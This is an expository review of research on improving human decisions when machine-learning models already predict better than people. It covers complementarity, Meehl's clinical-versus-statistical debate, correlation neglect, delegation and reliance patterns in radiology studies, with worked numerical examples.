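# Improving human decision-makers when machines already predict better than they do

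## What the claim says, and why a person still decides

Decision support is the use of computers to help a person choose what to do about a case. For example, a loan officer sees a score for each applicant, or a doctor sees an estimate of a patient's risk. In most such systems, the help is a prediction from a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. On a growing number of tasks, including some that doctors do, the model now predicts better than the person it helps, but the person usually still makes the decision.

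The common way to improve decisions in this arrangement is to make the model more accurate. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) objected in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021, that improving human decision-makers "is often conflated with improving machine accuracy". They called the two goals "materially different" in an earlier draft (2019). A person makes the decision after looking at the model's output, so the decision depends not only on the model's accuracy but also on whether the person believes the output and what else they know.

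Their set-up has four parts, which a loan application can illustrate. The case, *x*, is the applicant's file. The action, *a*, is to approve or deny the loan. The outcome, *y*, is whether the applicant would repay. The loss, ℓ(*y*, *a*), is the cost of taking action *a* when the outcome is *y*. If a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid, the officer should approve only when the chance of default is below one in six. Hilgard and colleagues consider only problems like this, where everybody agrees on the loss and the hard part is predicting *y*.

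An engineer who trains a predictive model looks for the one with the lowest expected loss on the assumption that somebody carries out whatever action each prediction implies. The bank's actual loss is a different quantity:

E[ℓ(*y*, *h*(γ(*x*), *s*))]

Here γ(*x*) is the advice the machine shows the officer, and *s* is side information, meaning facts about the case that the officer has and the machine lacks. The function *h* describes how the officer turns all this into an action. If the officer always does what the prediction implies, the two quantities are the same. Otherwise a better model may lower the bank's loss by a lot, by a little, or not at all, as when the officer ignores the advice. As a remedy, Hilgard and colleagues proposed training the machine on the decisions people make with its output.

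### Three accuracies

If all mistakes are equally bad, we can count correct decisions instead of measuring the loss. In an invented example, a bank knows the outcomes of 100 past loans. Its loan officer decides 70 of them correctly when working alone, so the officer's *unaided accuracy* is 70%. The model alone gets 80 right, so its *machine accuracy* is 80%. When the officer can see the model's answers, the officer gets 76 right, so the *assisted accuracy* is 76%.

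*Augmentation* means that assisted accuracy is higher than unaided accuracy. *Complementarity*, sometimes called synergy, means that assisted accuracy is higher than both unaided accuracy and the model's own accuracy. The bank achieved augmentation, with a gain of six points, but not complementarity, because it would have got four more loans right by letting the model decide alone.

Those four loans can be traced to the officer's overrides, the cases where the officer's final decision went against the model's recommendation. Say there were 14. In 5 of them the model was wrong and the officer corrected it, and in the other 9 the model was right and the officer introduced an error. That leaves 80 + 5 − 9 = 76 correct decisions. When the model is more accurate than the person and the choice is a simple yes or no, complementarity depends only on whether right overrides outnumber wrong ones. The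 9 wrong overrides are *under-reliance*, rejecting the model when it is right. The 15 model errors that the officer accepted are *over-reliance*, following the model when it is wrong. An officer who never overrode the model would score 80, ten points more than when working alone, but the whole gain would come from the model.

The general definition uses losses instead of percentages. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a team achieves complementarity when its loss is lower than both the person's and the machine's on the same task and data. The definition allows the team to reach an answer that neither first proposed, such as a third diagnosis when a doctor and a model start with different ones.

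A study that reports only how people did with and without the machine can therefore show augmentation but not complementarity. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, makes this point and recommends including all three baselines wherever the task allows. The difference matters in practice because the invented bank is close to the typical case. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools experiments on people working with AI, found augmentation on average but no complementarity.

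### Better decisions now, or better judgment later

"Improving the decision-maker" can mean improving the decisions a person makes with the machine's help, or improving their *retained skill*, which is how well they decide once the machine is gone. An officer who goes from 70% to 76% with the model on the screen has improved in the first sense. If the model were then switched off for a month, the same officer might score 74%, having learned something from it, or 65%, having got out of practice. Retained skill can't be inferred from the 76% figure.

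Hilgard and colleagues deal only with decisions made while the machine is present. They treat *h* as fixed or, if people adapt to the advice, as the end point of that adaptation, and they score the decisions people make with the advice in view. In *Beyond End Predictions*, a position paper for a 2022 workshop, Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues wanted both kinds of improvement. They thought the usual design, which shows people the machine's final answer, works against both, and argued that it moves people's attention from the task to the machine. They cited research in which people learned about the subject only when they got an explanation without a prediction. They were more tentative in warning of a lasting loss of skill, for which they relied on studies of other kinds of automation.

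Retained skill has no equivalent of complementarity because, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* notes, there is no meaningful machine-alone score to beat when the outcome is what a person has learned. Retained skill and performance with the machine still affect each other. A bank whose model never breaks down can manage with a loan officer whose skills have declined, until it needs that officer to notice that the model is wrong.

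### Meehl's formula and the broken leg

The finding that a formula predicts better than an expert is older than machine learning. The American psychologist Paul Meehl set it out in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgment with simple statistical rules. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates the conditions of the comparison, which people tend to forget: the question has a short list of possible answers, the clinician and the rule get the same data, and the score is an average over many cases.

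In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared a cut-off of ten points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. For men forecast to keep to their parole, the points were right 86% of the time and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. For men forecast to violate it, the points were right 51% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The margins are mostly small, though the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" and the points gave a forecast for every man. Later results look similar. Recht reports that in Grove and colleagues' (2000) review of 136 comparisons, the formula was clearly ahead in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and clinicians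 were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%.

Recht argues that this result almost follows from the rules of the contest. Among applicants with identical files, let *q* be the share who repay. Treating them all alike, in whatever way suits *q*, gives the best average score. If *q* is 90%, approving the whole group is right 90% of the time. Suppose an officer instead turns down one applicant in ten because of a bad feeling. If that feeling rests on nothing outside the file, it picks people more or less at random, and the officer is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 of the cases, or 82%. The rule needs only a good estimate of *q*, which past records supply as long as the future resembles the past. Recht adds that this is often an unsafe assumption about people, and that rules become outdated unless somebody maintains them.

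That argument holds only if the officer has no information beyond the file. Meehl's own counter-example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays according to the statistical table, but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg is right to override the table. Meehl accepted this, but asked how often clinicians turn out to be right when they say a case is different. The invented loan officer was right 5 times in 14. Some of that officer's hunches identify real exceptions, but the officer has no reliable way to tell which ones.

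A second tradition started from what computers might do for human thinking. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described a partnership in which people set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results while computers do the routine work. In 1957 he logged his own working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to preparing to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He also left to people the situations too improbable to program in advance, which include broken-leg cases. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, wanted to improve a larger system, "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology". In his example, an architect designs a building on a screen, and the computer works out what time of day a window will throw glare onto the road.

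Neither man had to ask whether the computer would do better alone, because on the problems they had in mind it plainly would not. Licklider expected machines to do better alone in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. Hilgard and colleagues present their work as a step in this augmentation programme, but they study the case Meehl described, in which the machine already predicts better than the person.

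### Reasons to leave the decision with a person

If a machine predicts better than a person, one option is to let it decide. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, suggest asking any institution that is considering a model whether a person must keep control of the final decision, and whether that person is likely to know things that the model's training data left out. If both answers are no, they expect automation to do better. A more accurate machine would undermine some of the usual reasons for answering yes, but not others.

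Of the reasons for a person to decide, side information bears most directly on accuracy, because the person may have or be able to get facts the machine lacks. A loan officer may have heard this morning that the applicant's employer is closing, and a doctor can order another test or ask the patient a question. Whether this advantage remains depends on how the machine improved. If it makes better use of the same file, the news about the employer is as useful as before. If it draws on more sources, the officer's advantage shrinks, and Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records that no formula of Meehl's time could have used. The person also has to use the extra facts well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which, beyond a certain level of machine capability, it is better to bypass the person, because mistakes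 in using the machine's advice outweigh the benefit of the person's own knowledge. That level is lower when the person's knowledge overlaps more with the machine's.

A stronger reason for a person to decide is that the loss leaves out some aims. The bank's loss counts defaults and lost customers, but not whether refusals fall mostly on one neighbourhood. Liu and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where an algorithm may aim at yield (the share of admitted students who enrol) while the college also wants its students to do well and its classes to be diverse. Predicting *y* better doesn't help, because the problem is in the loss, ℓ. Adding the missing aim to the loss would help if the people concerned agreed on what it is and how much it should weigh, but often they do not. Until it is added, anyone who uses the loss to count correct decisions will record an override made for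 fairness as an error. However, people may not reliably protect such aims. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes human involvement as a widely adopted safeguard, intended partly to bring in fairness, but reports that its effects are mixed, in part because people often accept wrong recommendations.

Agency, the wish to use one's own judgment, matters mainly to the person deciding. Hilgard and colleagues cite evidence that people who are left only to check a machine's answers become reluctant to adopt them and sometimes go against them. Making the machine more accurate does little to fix this, since in the studies they cite, people's agreement with a model did not rise in proportion to its accuracy.

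The people affected by a decision also have views on who should make it. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 777 participants in the United States to one of four scenarios: a medical insurance premium, a job application, a prison sentence or a mortgage. In three of the four, participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker. They valued human judgment, an understanding of context, and the ability to consider things that can't be quantified. These are opinions about imagined cases, and they may partly reflect a belief that people get more cases right, which a better machine could eventually disprove. But if people want a human to consider their case, a more accurate machine won't satisfy that preference.

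Of the reasons to keep a person in charge of a decision, legal and moral responsibility depends least on how well the machine predicts. Liu and colleagues note that liability or accountability may rule out automating treatment decisions in medicine, for example. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues on moral grounds that a person must be involved somewhere in the decision, because only people can bear responsibility. In lending, the European Union's AI Act lists financial decision-making among its high-risk uses, as Bosri and colleagues point out, though that listing does not by itself require a person to make each decision. A more accurate model does not change the law, though a legislature could. The weakness of this reason is that it requires a person but not that person's judgment. When the officer must sign and knows nothing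 beyond the file, Liu and colleagues see the designer's task as persuading the officer to accept the model's advice as often as possible. If the designer fully succeeds, the officer is answerable for decisions that the model makes.

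## Theory: why a more accurate machine can lead to worse joint decisions

A model that only repeats what a loan officer already knows can't improve the officer's decisions, however accurate it is. The gain from advice depends on how much it adds to what the person knows and how well the person combines the advice with that knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Saurabh Amin and five co-authors, February 2026) measures both separately and works out how each changes as the machine improves.

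### What a signal adds

In this framework, a signal is anything that carries information about the outcome *y*. The person's own knowledge is one signal, *H*, and the machine's advice is another, *A*. The value of a signal, v(*S*), is how much the best possible use of it would lower the expected loss, compared with taking the best single action in every case. For example, if 90% of a bank's applicants repay, approving everyone is wrong 10% of the time, so a signal that could bring the error rate down to 4% has a value of six percentage points.

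For a person who already has *H*, the relevant quantity is the marginal value of the advice:

v(*A* | *H*) = v(*A*, *H*) − v(*H*)

This can be much smaller than v(*A*), the value of the machine's signal by itself. A machine that reads the same X-ray as a radiologist might help a layperson a great deal but hardly help the radiologist at all.

It can also be much larger. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy, and they use different evidence, so their errors are independent. If only one of them has examined the patient and raised a flag, the chance that the patient is sick is still only 6.5%. A doctor who treats only when disease is more likely than not would never act on one flag, so neither signal has value alone. When both raise a flag, the chance is 83% and the doctor treats, so the machine has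 value that testing it alone would not show.

Marginal value assumes perfect use, and people don't use advice perfectly. The framework's central result splits the realised gain into two parts:

(loss without the machine) − (loss with the machine) = v(*A* | *H*) − behavioural penalty

The behavioural penalty measures how far the person's decisions are from those of an ideal reasoner with the same information. For squared error, it is the average squared difference between the person's answer and the ideal one. The equation also holds for log loss, a common way to score probabilities. When the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person would have done better without the machine.

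### Counting the same evidence twice

One way to misuse advice is *correlation neglect*, treating the machine's advice as independent of one's own evidence when both rest partly on the same facts. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, and a machine analyses the same X-ray and also reports pneumonia. The doctor becomes more confident, but has mostly counted the same shadow twice. Experiments have found correlation neglect in several settings, including one with radiologists.

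In a small example, a person wants to estimate what a house will sell for and has no prior idea of the price. Each source of evidence equals the true price plus independent noise with a variance of 1, in some suitable unit. The person and the machine each average the sources they have. An average of *n* sources has an error variance of 1/*n*, which here equals its average squared error, so lower is better. The person has four sources, so their error variance is 0.25.

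The person weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance and so equals the number of sources behind it. This method would be right if the two estimates shared no sources.

Machine P has only one source, which is also one of the person's four. The person gives their own estimate a weight of 4/5 and the machine's a weight of 1/5. The combined estimate is (2s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)/5, so the shared source, s₁, counts double. Its error variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/25, or 0.28, which is higher than that of the person's own estimate. The person wrongly believes the estimate has improved, because five separate sources would have given a variance of 0.20.

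Machine Q has all four of the person's sources and one more. The pair's estimate counts four sources twice and the fifth once, so its error variance is 17/81, or about 0.21. Machine R has one of the person's sources and two new ones. With R, the pair's estimate counts one source twice and five once, so its error variance is 9/49, or about 0.18.

| | Machine P | Machine Q | Machine R |
|---|---|---|---|
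| Sources shared with the person | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| New sources | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Error variance, machine alone | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Error variance, pair | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Error variance, ideal use | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Marginal value | 0 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| Behavioural penalty | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Change from the person's 0.25 | 0.030 worse | 0.040 better | 0.066 better |

R predicts less accurately than Q but is a better adviser because it adds two new facts where Q adds one. Even an ideal reasoner would prefer R's advice. The behavioural penalty doesn't explain R's advantage, since the penalty is larger for R than for Q. The harm from P, however, comes entirely from the penalty, because an ideal reasoner would ignore P and stay at 0.25.

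The ideal figure for R assumes that the person remembers their four sources separately and knows which of them R used. That person can subtract the shared source from R's estimate and count each of the six sources once. Somebody who remembered only the average of their own four sources could do no better than 11/60, or 0.183, and the naive method comes within 0.001 of that. So nearly all the penalty with R comes from not knowing which source the person and R share. This is a reason to show people which facts the machine used.

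A designer could also remove the overlap by having Q report only its fifth source. Q's own error variance would rise from 0.20 to 1.00, but the pair's would fall from 0.21 to 0.20 because the person's assumption of independence would be correct. This matches the framework's recommendation to train machines to predict what people miss. To do that, a developer has to find out what people already know.

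Distrusting machines in general is a poor remedy. If the person gave every machine half the weight, the pair would do better with P (0.26 instead of 0.28) but slightly worse with Q (0.22 instead of 0.21) and R (0.19 instead of 0.18).

### From impairment to automation

The share of the machine's sources that the person already has is the overlap, λ. It is 1 for P, 0.8 for Q and one third for R. With *n* sources for the person, *m* for the machine, *k* in common, and prior knowledge worth *n*₀ sources, the pair's error variance under correlation neglect is

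1/*T* + 2*k*/*T*², where *T* = *n*₀ + *n* + *m*

The first term is the error variance the pair would have if all the sources were different. The second is the increase from having *k* of them in common. The person alone has an error variance of 1/(*n*₀ + *n*), and the machine alone 1/(*n*₀ + *m*). For any machine, the best arrangement is the one with the lowest of these three variances.

If the overlap is below one half, even a weak machine helps, and the pair beats both parties (complementarity) until the machine becomes very strong. The machine then does better alone, which the framework calls automation. If the overlap is somewhat more than one half, a weak machine makes the person worse, as P does, which is called impairment. The machine starts to help only when *m* exceeds (*n*₀ + *n*)(2λ − 1), which is 2.4 sources for the person with four sources and an overlap of 0.8. As *m* rises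 past that threshold, the result is first complementarity and then automation.

With still more overlap, the pair is never best. The person should decide alone until the machine becomes more accurate, and then the machine should decide alone. The boundary is at λ = ½ + *n*/(2(*n*₀ + *n*)), which is three quarters if the person's evidence and the prior knowledge are equally precise. In the house example there is no prior knowledge, so the boundary is 1 and the pair is best at some stage unless the overlap is complete.

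These patterns assume that the overlap stays the same as the machine improves. This is reasonable if the machine draws its facts at random from a large pool, because it will then pick up familiar and unfamiliar ones in roughly constant proportions. The overlap then depends more on the field of work than on the generation of machine. It would change if the machine gained access to a new kind of data, or if people began to look at different things.

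More information never harms ideal reasoners, because they can always ignore it. In this framework, for such a person, a more accurate machine is also more helpful as long as the overlap doesn't change, and automation is never the best arrangement. All the harm from P, and all the advantage of letting Q decide alone, therefore come from how people use the advice. Training or a better display could reduce both.

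If people don't learn to use the machine better, the machine alone will eventually outperform the pair. Suppose R grows from three sources to nine and shares three of them with the person, so that the overlap is still one third. R alone now has an error variance of 1/9, or 0.111, while the pair has 19/169, or 0.112. An ideal reasoner with all ten distinct sources would reach 0.100, so the person's one extra source could still help, but double-counting the three shared sources adds more error than the extra source removes.

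The framework's claim that this outcome is inevitable is too strong. Its formulas imply that the machine alone can overtake the pair only once it has more than half of the person's evidence. If the machine could never get three of the person's four sources, such as impressions from a conversation with the seller, the pair would stay ahead however many new sources the machine found. But the lead would become very small. If the machine had 100 sources, its error variance would be 0.0100 and the pair's would be 0.0098.

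### When the pair can only choose between two answers

In the house example, a pair can beat both its members on the same case because one estimate may be too high and the other too low. A yes-or-no decision has no answer in between, so if the officer and the model are both wrong about a loan, choosing between their answers won't help.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies a model closer to this situation. It divides cases into groups, and within each group the person has one loss rate and the machine another. It assumes that the pair's loss in each group is a weighted average of the two. Complementarity is then impossible if one party is at least as good as the other in every group, or if the person gives the machine the same weight in every group. Machine R doesn't contradict this, although it is less accurate than the person on every house.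 In that example the person averages estimates, so errors can cancel and the pair's loss can fall below both individual losses, which the model's assumption rules out within a group.

Their example is a doctor who grades the severity of a disease in two equally common kinds of patient. The doctor alone is off by 0.75 grades on average and the machine by 0.50. The three versions below keep these averages and change only the spread of the errors and the doctor's weights.

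| | Doctor's loss, by kind of patient | Machine's loss | Doctor's weight on own judgment | Pair's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reliance | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Better reliance | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Better reliance, wider spread | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.45 |

Only the last pair beats the machine. In general, a pair beats the machine when the doctor's weight on their own judgment covaries strongly enough, across patients, with the amount by which the machine's loss exceeds the doctor's. This covariance is large when the doctor relies on the machine where it is strong and on themselves where it is weak. It must exceed the gap between the two average losses multiplied by the doctor's average weight on their own judgment. In the last row, the covariance is 0.175 and the product is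 0.125, and the difference of 0.05 equals the pair's lead over the machine. A machine with a better average widens the gap and so makes it harder for the pair to beat the machine, unless its errors also become more different from the doctor's.

Donahue and colleagues proved that complementarity of this kind always leaves some group worse off than with the doctor alone. If the pair did better than the doctor in every group, the machine would have to be at least as good as the pair in every group, and then the pair couldn't beat the machine overall. In the last row, the second kind of patient has a loss of 0.35 with the doctor alone and 0.46 with the pair. This matters for fairness if the groups differ by race or sex.

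The best possible weights are 0 and 1. The machine decides for all the patients of the first kind and the doctor for all those of the second, which lowers the average loss to 0.275. Giving each case wholly to the person or wholly to the machine is called *delegation*. Computer scientists train systems to divide cases this way and call it "learning to defer". The person who receives a case doesn't see the machine's answer, so they can't misuse it and there is no behavioural penalty.

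Delegation assigns each case to one party, so the two can't pool their evidence about it. In the house example, one party is better on every house, so delegation assigns every house to that party. This gives 0.25 with P and 0.20 with Q, better than the 0.28 and 0.21 the pair reached with advice. With R, delegation gives 0.25, clearly worse than the 0.18 the pair reached with advice.

### Knowing whom to believe

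Both delegation and well-chosen weights require knowing whether the officer or the machine is more likely to be right about a given case. Their confidence, stated as a probability of repayment, is not enough to determine this, even if both are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the loans to which each gives an 80% chance of repayment are repaid. An invented set of 34 loans shows this.

| Number of loans | Officer's probability | Machine's probability | Outcome |
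|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | default |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | repaid |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | repaid |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | default |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | repaid |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | repaid |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. For example, the officer gives five loans a 40% chance of repayment, and two of them are repaid. If each party approves the loans it puts above 50%, each is right about 29 loans. Averaging the two probabilities, or following the more confident prediction, gets only 28 right. Someone who had studied past cases would notice that every loan that one party puts at 40% and the other at 80% ends in default, and could get all 34 right.

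Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. Any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situation, be less accurate than the worst party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. Their proof builds such a situation out of pieces like the ones in the table. A person who knows that the machine is calibrated knows how often it is right when it reports 80%, but not how often it is right when it reports 80% and they themselves think 40%.

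The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain. That party is then always right, so following it is safe, but 95% certainty isn't enough. In the table, following the machine when it reports 100% and the officer otherwise gets 31 loans right, more than either party gets alone. Meehl's broken leg is a case of this kind, in which the person is the one who is certain.

The theorem rules out guaranteed gains but does not establish how often gains occur in practice. It also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. Under squared error, the average of two probabilities is never less accurate than the worse one. Peng and colleagues attribute the success of combination in other settings to independent errors or to a record of how the parties' answers and the outcomes occur together.

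Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs did the same task. The researchers then used a statistical model, fitted to photographs with known answers, to combine the judgments of two people, two programs, or one of each. Confidence scores correlated at about 0.4 between a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs. As a result, a person and a program could sometimes be more accurate together than two people, even when the program alone was less accurate than people.

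This study used a different test of complementarity from the rest of this literature, requiring a person paired with a program to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of programs. The mixed pair passed only when the person and the program had fairly similar accuracy. According to the study's theory, the gap in accuracy could be larger if their judgments were uncorrelated, but it would still have limits. Pooling the judgments also worked better with information about how confident each party was and which categories each tended to confuse. For the most distorted photographs, the pooled judgment was right 75% of the time with all this information and 64% with none of it. A statistical model combined the judgments, so the experiment measures how much information the two signals contain together, not how much of it a person would manage to use.

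Often there is no record of the machine's accuracy to learn from. A scientist can get a language model to forecast the results of 100 experiments in a few minutes, but has to run the experiments to find out how good the forecasts are. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models what a rational person can do in this situation. The person knows their own reliability and how the machine's forecasts compare with their own, but knows only the minimum for how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. If they knew that relationship exactly, any advice that wasn't redundant would help. Without that knowledge, they can still avoid harm by ignoring the machine. They can be sure of a gain if the machine's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own. If the errors are positively correlated, so that both tend to miss in the same direction,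 a gain is certain only when the machine is good enough, and the person poor enough, to make up for it.

In practice the correlation tends to be positive. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts for 43 survey experiments in social science. They then tried several prompts meant to make the model think differently from people. One asked it to reason as a contrarian, and the results were close to a real-life version of machines Q and R:

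| | Error correlation with people | Model's squared error | Squared error when combined with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future events, ordinary prompt | 0.96 | 0.451 | 0.154 |
| Future events, contrarian prompt | 0.50 | 0.216 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary prompt | 0.22 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian prompt | −0.34 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |

On future events, the contrarian prompt more than halved the model's error, but the combined forecast hardly changed. On the survey experiments, it made the model less accurate and the combined forecast slightly better. The gains are small relative to the error of people's forecasts alone, which was 0.00524 after statistical correction. The forecasts were again combined with a cautious formula. Of all the attempts, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation negative.

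### Training a machine for the pair

If accuracy alone is the wrong target, a developer could train the machine for the quality of the joint decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this for a simple form of teamwork. The machine gives an answer and a confidence level. The person either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the problem from scratch, which takes effort. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs β points, and solving the problem costs a further *c*. If the person solves problems correctly with probability *q*, and takes the machine's confidence at face value, they should accept whenever that confidence is at least

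*q* − *c*/(1 + β)

For a person who never makes a mistake, with *c* = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the person won't use the machine's answer.

A less accurate machine can be more useful to a team. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a person accepts the machine's answer when it is confident and solves the rest themselves, earning one point for each correct answer they accept and an average of half a point for each case they solve. One machine is confident about 50 cases and right about all of them, and it is right about 35 of the other 50. Its accuracy is 85%, and the team earns 50 + 25 = 75 points. A second machine is confident about 60 cases and right about all of them, but it is right about only 22 of the other 40. Its accuracy is 82%, but the team earns 60 + 20 = 80 points, because the person can accept 10 more correct answers and the machine's errors are all in cases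 the person solves without it.

Bansal and colleagues trained machines to maximise the team's expected score and compared them with machines trained in the usual way. When the task was to predict from hospital records which patients would die, the new linear model was slightly less accurate (87.7% instead of 88.1%), and its expected score rose from 0.69 to 0.76. But the expected score depends on the probabilities that the machine assigns, and the score the team would actually have earned fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The actual score fell on all four real datasets, for both types of model tested. An exhaustive search on simplified data found models with higher actual scores on four of six datasets, mostly by small margins, so models that improve the team's score exist, but this training method mostly failed to find them. The users in the study were simulated, and were assumed to be rational and,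 in the main comparison, never wrong.

*Designing Behavior-Aware AI*, a 2024 conference paper by Mahmood, Lu and Yin, assumes more realistically that people tend to follow a machine when they are unsure of their own answer. Suppose a person follows it whenever their confidence *C* is below some threshold, and the developer knows only how thresholds vary from person to person. Let *F*(*C*) be the chance that the threshold is below *C*. The team's expected loss on a case is then *F*(*C*) times the person's loss plus 1 − *F*(*C*) times the machine's loss. The developer controls only the machine's loss, so they should weight each training case by 1 − *F*(*C*). If all thresholds are equally likely, the weight is 1 − *C*, and training concentrates on the cases people are least sure about.

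They tested this with 130 people, who had to identify easy objects, such as golf balls, and dog breeds that look alike. The standard machine was right about 73% of the images and the reweighted one about 67%. People advised by the standard machine got 68% right, and those advised by the reweighted one got 75%. The reweighted machine was much worse on the easy objects, where people mostly didn't need help, and better on the dogs. In a separate pilot with different images, people without any advice got 66% right. The researchers had stopped training both machines early, because a fully trained one would have been so accurate that people could have added little.

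## Measurement: how gains are credited to the person, the machine or their combination

Assisted accuracy can rise without anyone's judgment improving. The loan officer from the first section gets 70 loans in 100 right alone, and the model gets 80 right. If the officer copied the model on a random 60% of loans and decided the rest alone, the expected score would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76, the same as in the original example. The officer would judge loans no better than before and have no idea when the model is wrong, so the whole gain would come from the model.

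To find out what a gain consists of, researchers need at least a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice.

### Eight patterns of reliance

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, start from such records. On a yes-or-no question, the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations, or reliance patterns. They counted the patterns in seven studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then gave a final one. In one of these studies, radiologists judged knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated machine:

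| First answer | Machine | Final answer | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | A shared error stood | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | The radiologist dropped a shared error | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | The radiologist rejected a correction | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | The radiologist accepted a correction | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | The radiologist gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one | 21 |
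| right | wrong | right | The radiologist kept a right answer against the machine | 202 |
| right | right | wrong | The radiologist dropped a right answer that the machine shared | 11 |
| right | right | right | A shared right answer stood | 947 |

The table covers 1,548 decisions. The paper gives 12 radiologists and 120 scans, which would make 1,440, and does not explain the difference. The radiologists' first answers were right 76% of the time, the machine's answers 80% and the final answers 77%. After seeing the machine's advice, the radiologists corrected 47 wrong answers and changed 32 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 15. That is augmentation, but the final answers were right 46 fewer times than the machine's.

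Campagner and colleagues proved the rule that the first section applied to the loan officer: when the machine is more accurate than the person, complementarity occurs if and only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones. They assume that the person never changes an answer the machine agrees with, so every override is a first answer that the person keeps when the machine disagrees. The radiologists kept 202 right answers and 238 wrong ones in such cases, so they did not meet the condition, with 36 more wrong overrides than right ones.

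The radiologists broke the assumption 12 times by changing an answer that matched the machine's. Campagner and colleagues therefore give an exact condition that allows for such changes. It counts every final answer that differs from the machine's as an override, whatever the person's first answer was. By this count, the radiologists made 203 right overrides and 249 wrong ones, so they gave 46 fewer right answers than the machine.

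### Did the radiologists give in to the machine?

Complementarity appeared in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that "strong AI performance can inadvertently suppress human involvement", so that people stop correcting the machine's errors.

The knee MRI counts point instead to under-reliance on the machine as the main problem. In 223 decisions only the radiologist's first answer was right, and the radiologist kept it in 202 of them, or 91%. In 284 decisions only the machine was right, and the radiologist adopted its answer in just 46, or 16%. If the radiologists had kept every right first answer, including those the machine shared, they would have finished with 1,228 correct answers, still 14 short of the machine's 1,242. If they had instead accepted 93 of the machine's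 284 corrections, about a third, they would have beaten it.

The radiologists' choices were not quite random. They kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 decisions where they disagreed with the machine, and were right in 248 of the 507. Keeping their own answer equally often but at random would have produced about 231 right answers. The net gain of 15 therefore consists of about 8 answers from sometimes copying a more accurate machine and 17 from some ability to tell when to copy it, minus 10 from changing answers that both had given. The ability to tell when to copy was weak, since the radiologists kept their own answer in 91% of disagreements when the machine was wrong and in 84% when it was right.

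The other studies look similar:

| Study | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Doctors with machine | Corrections accepted | Right answers kept against the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
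| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
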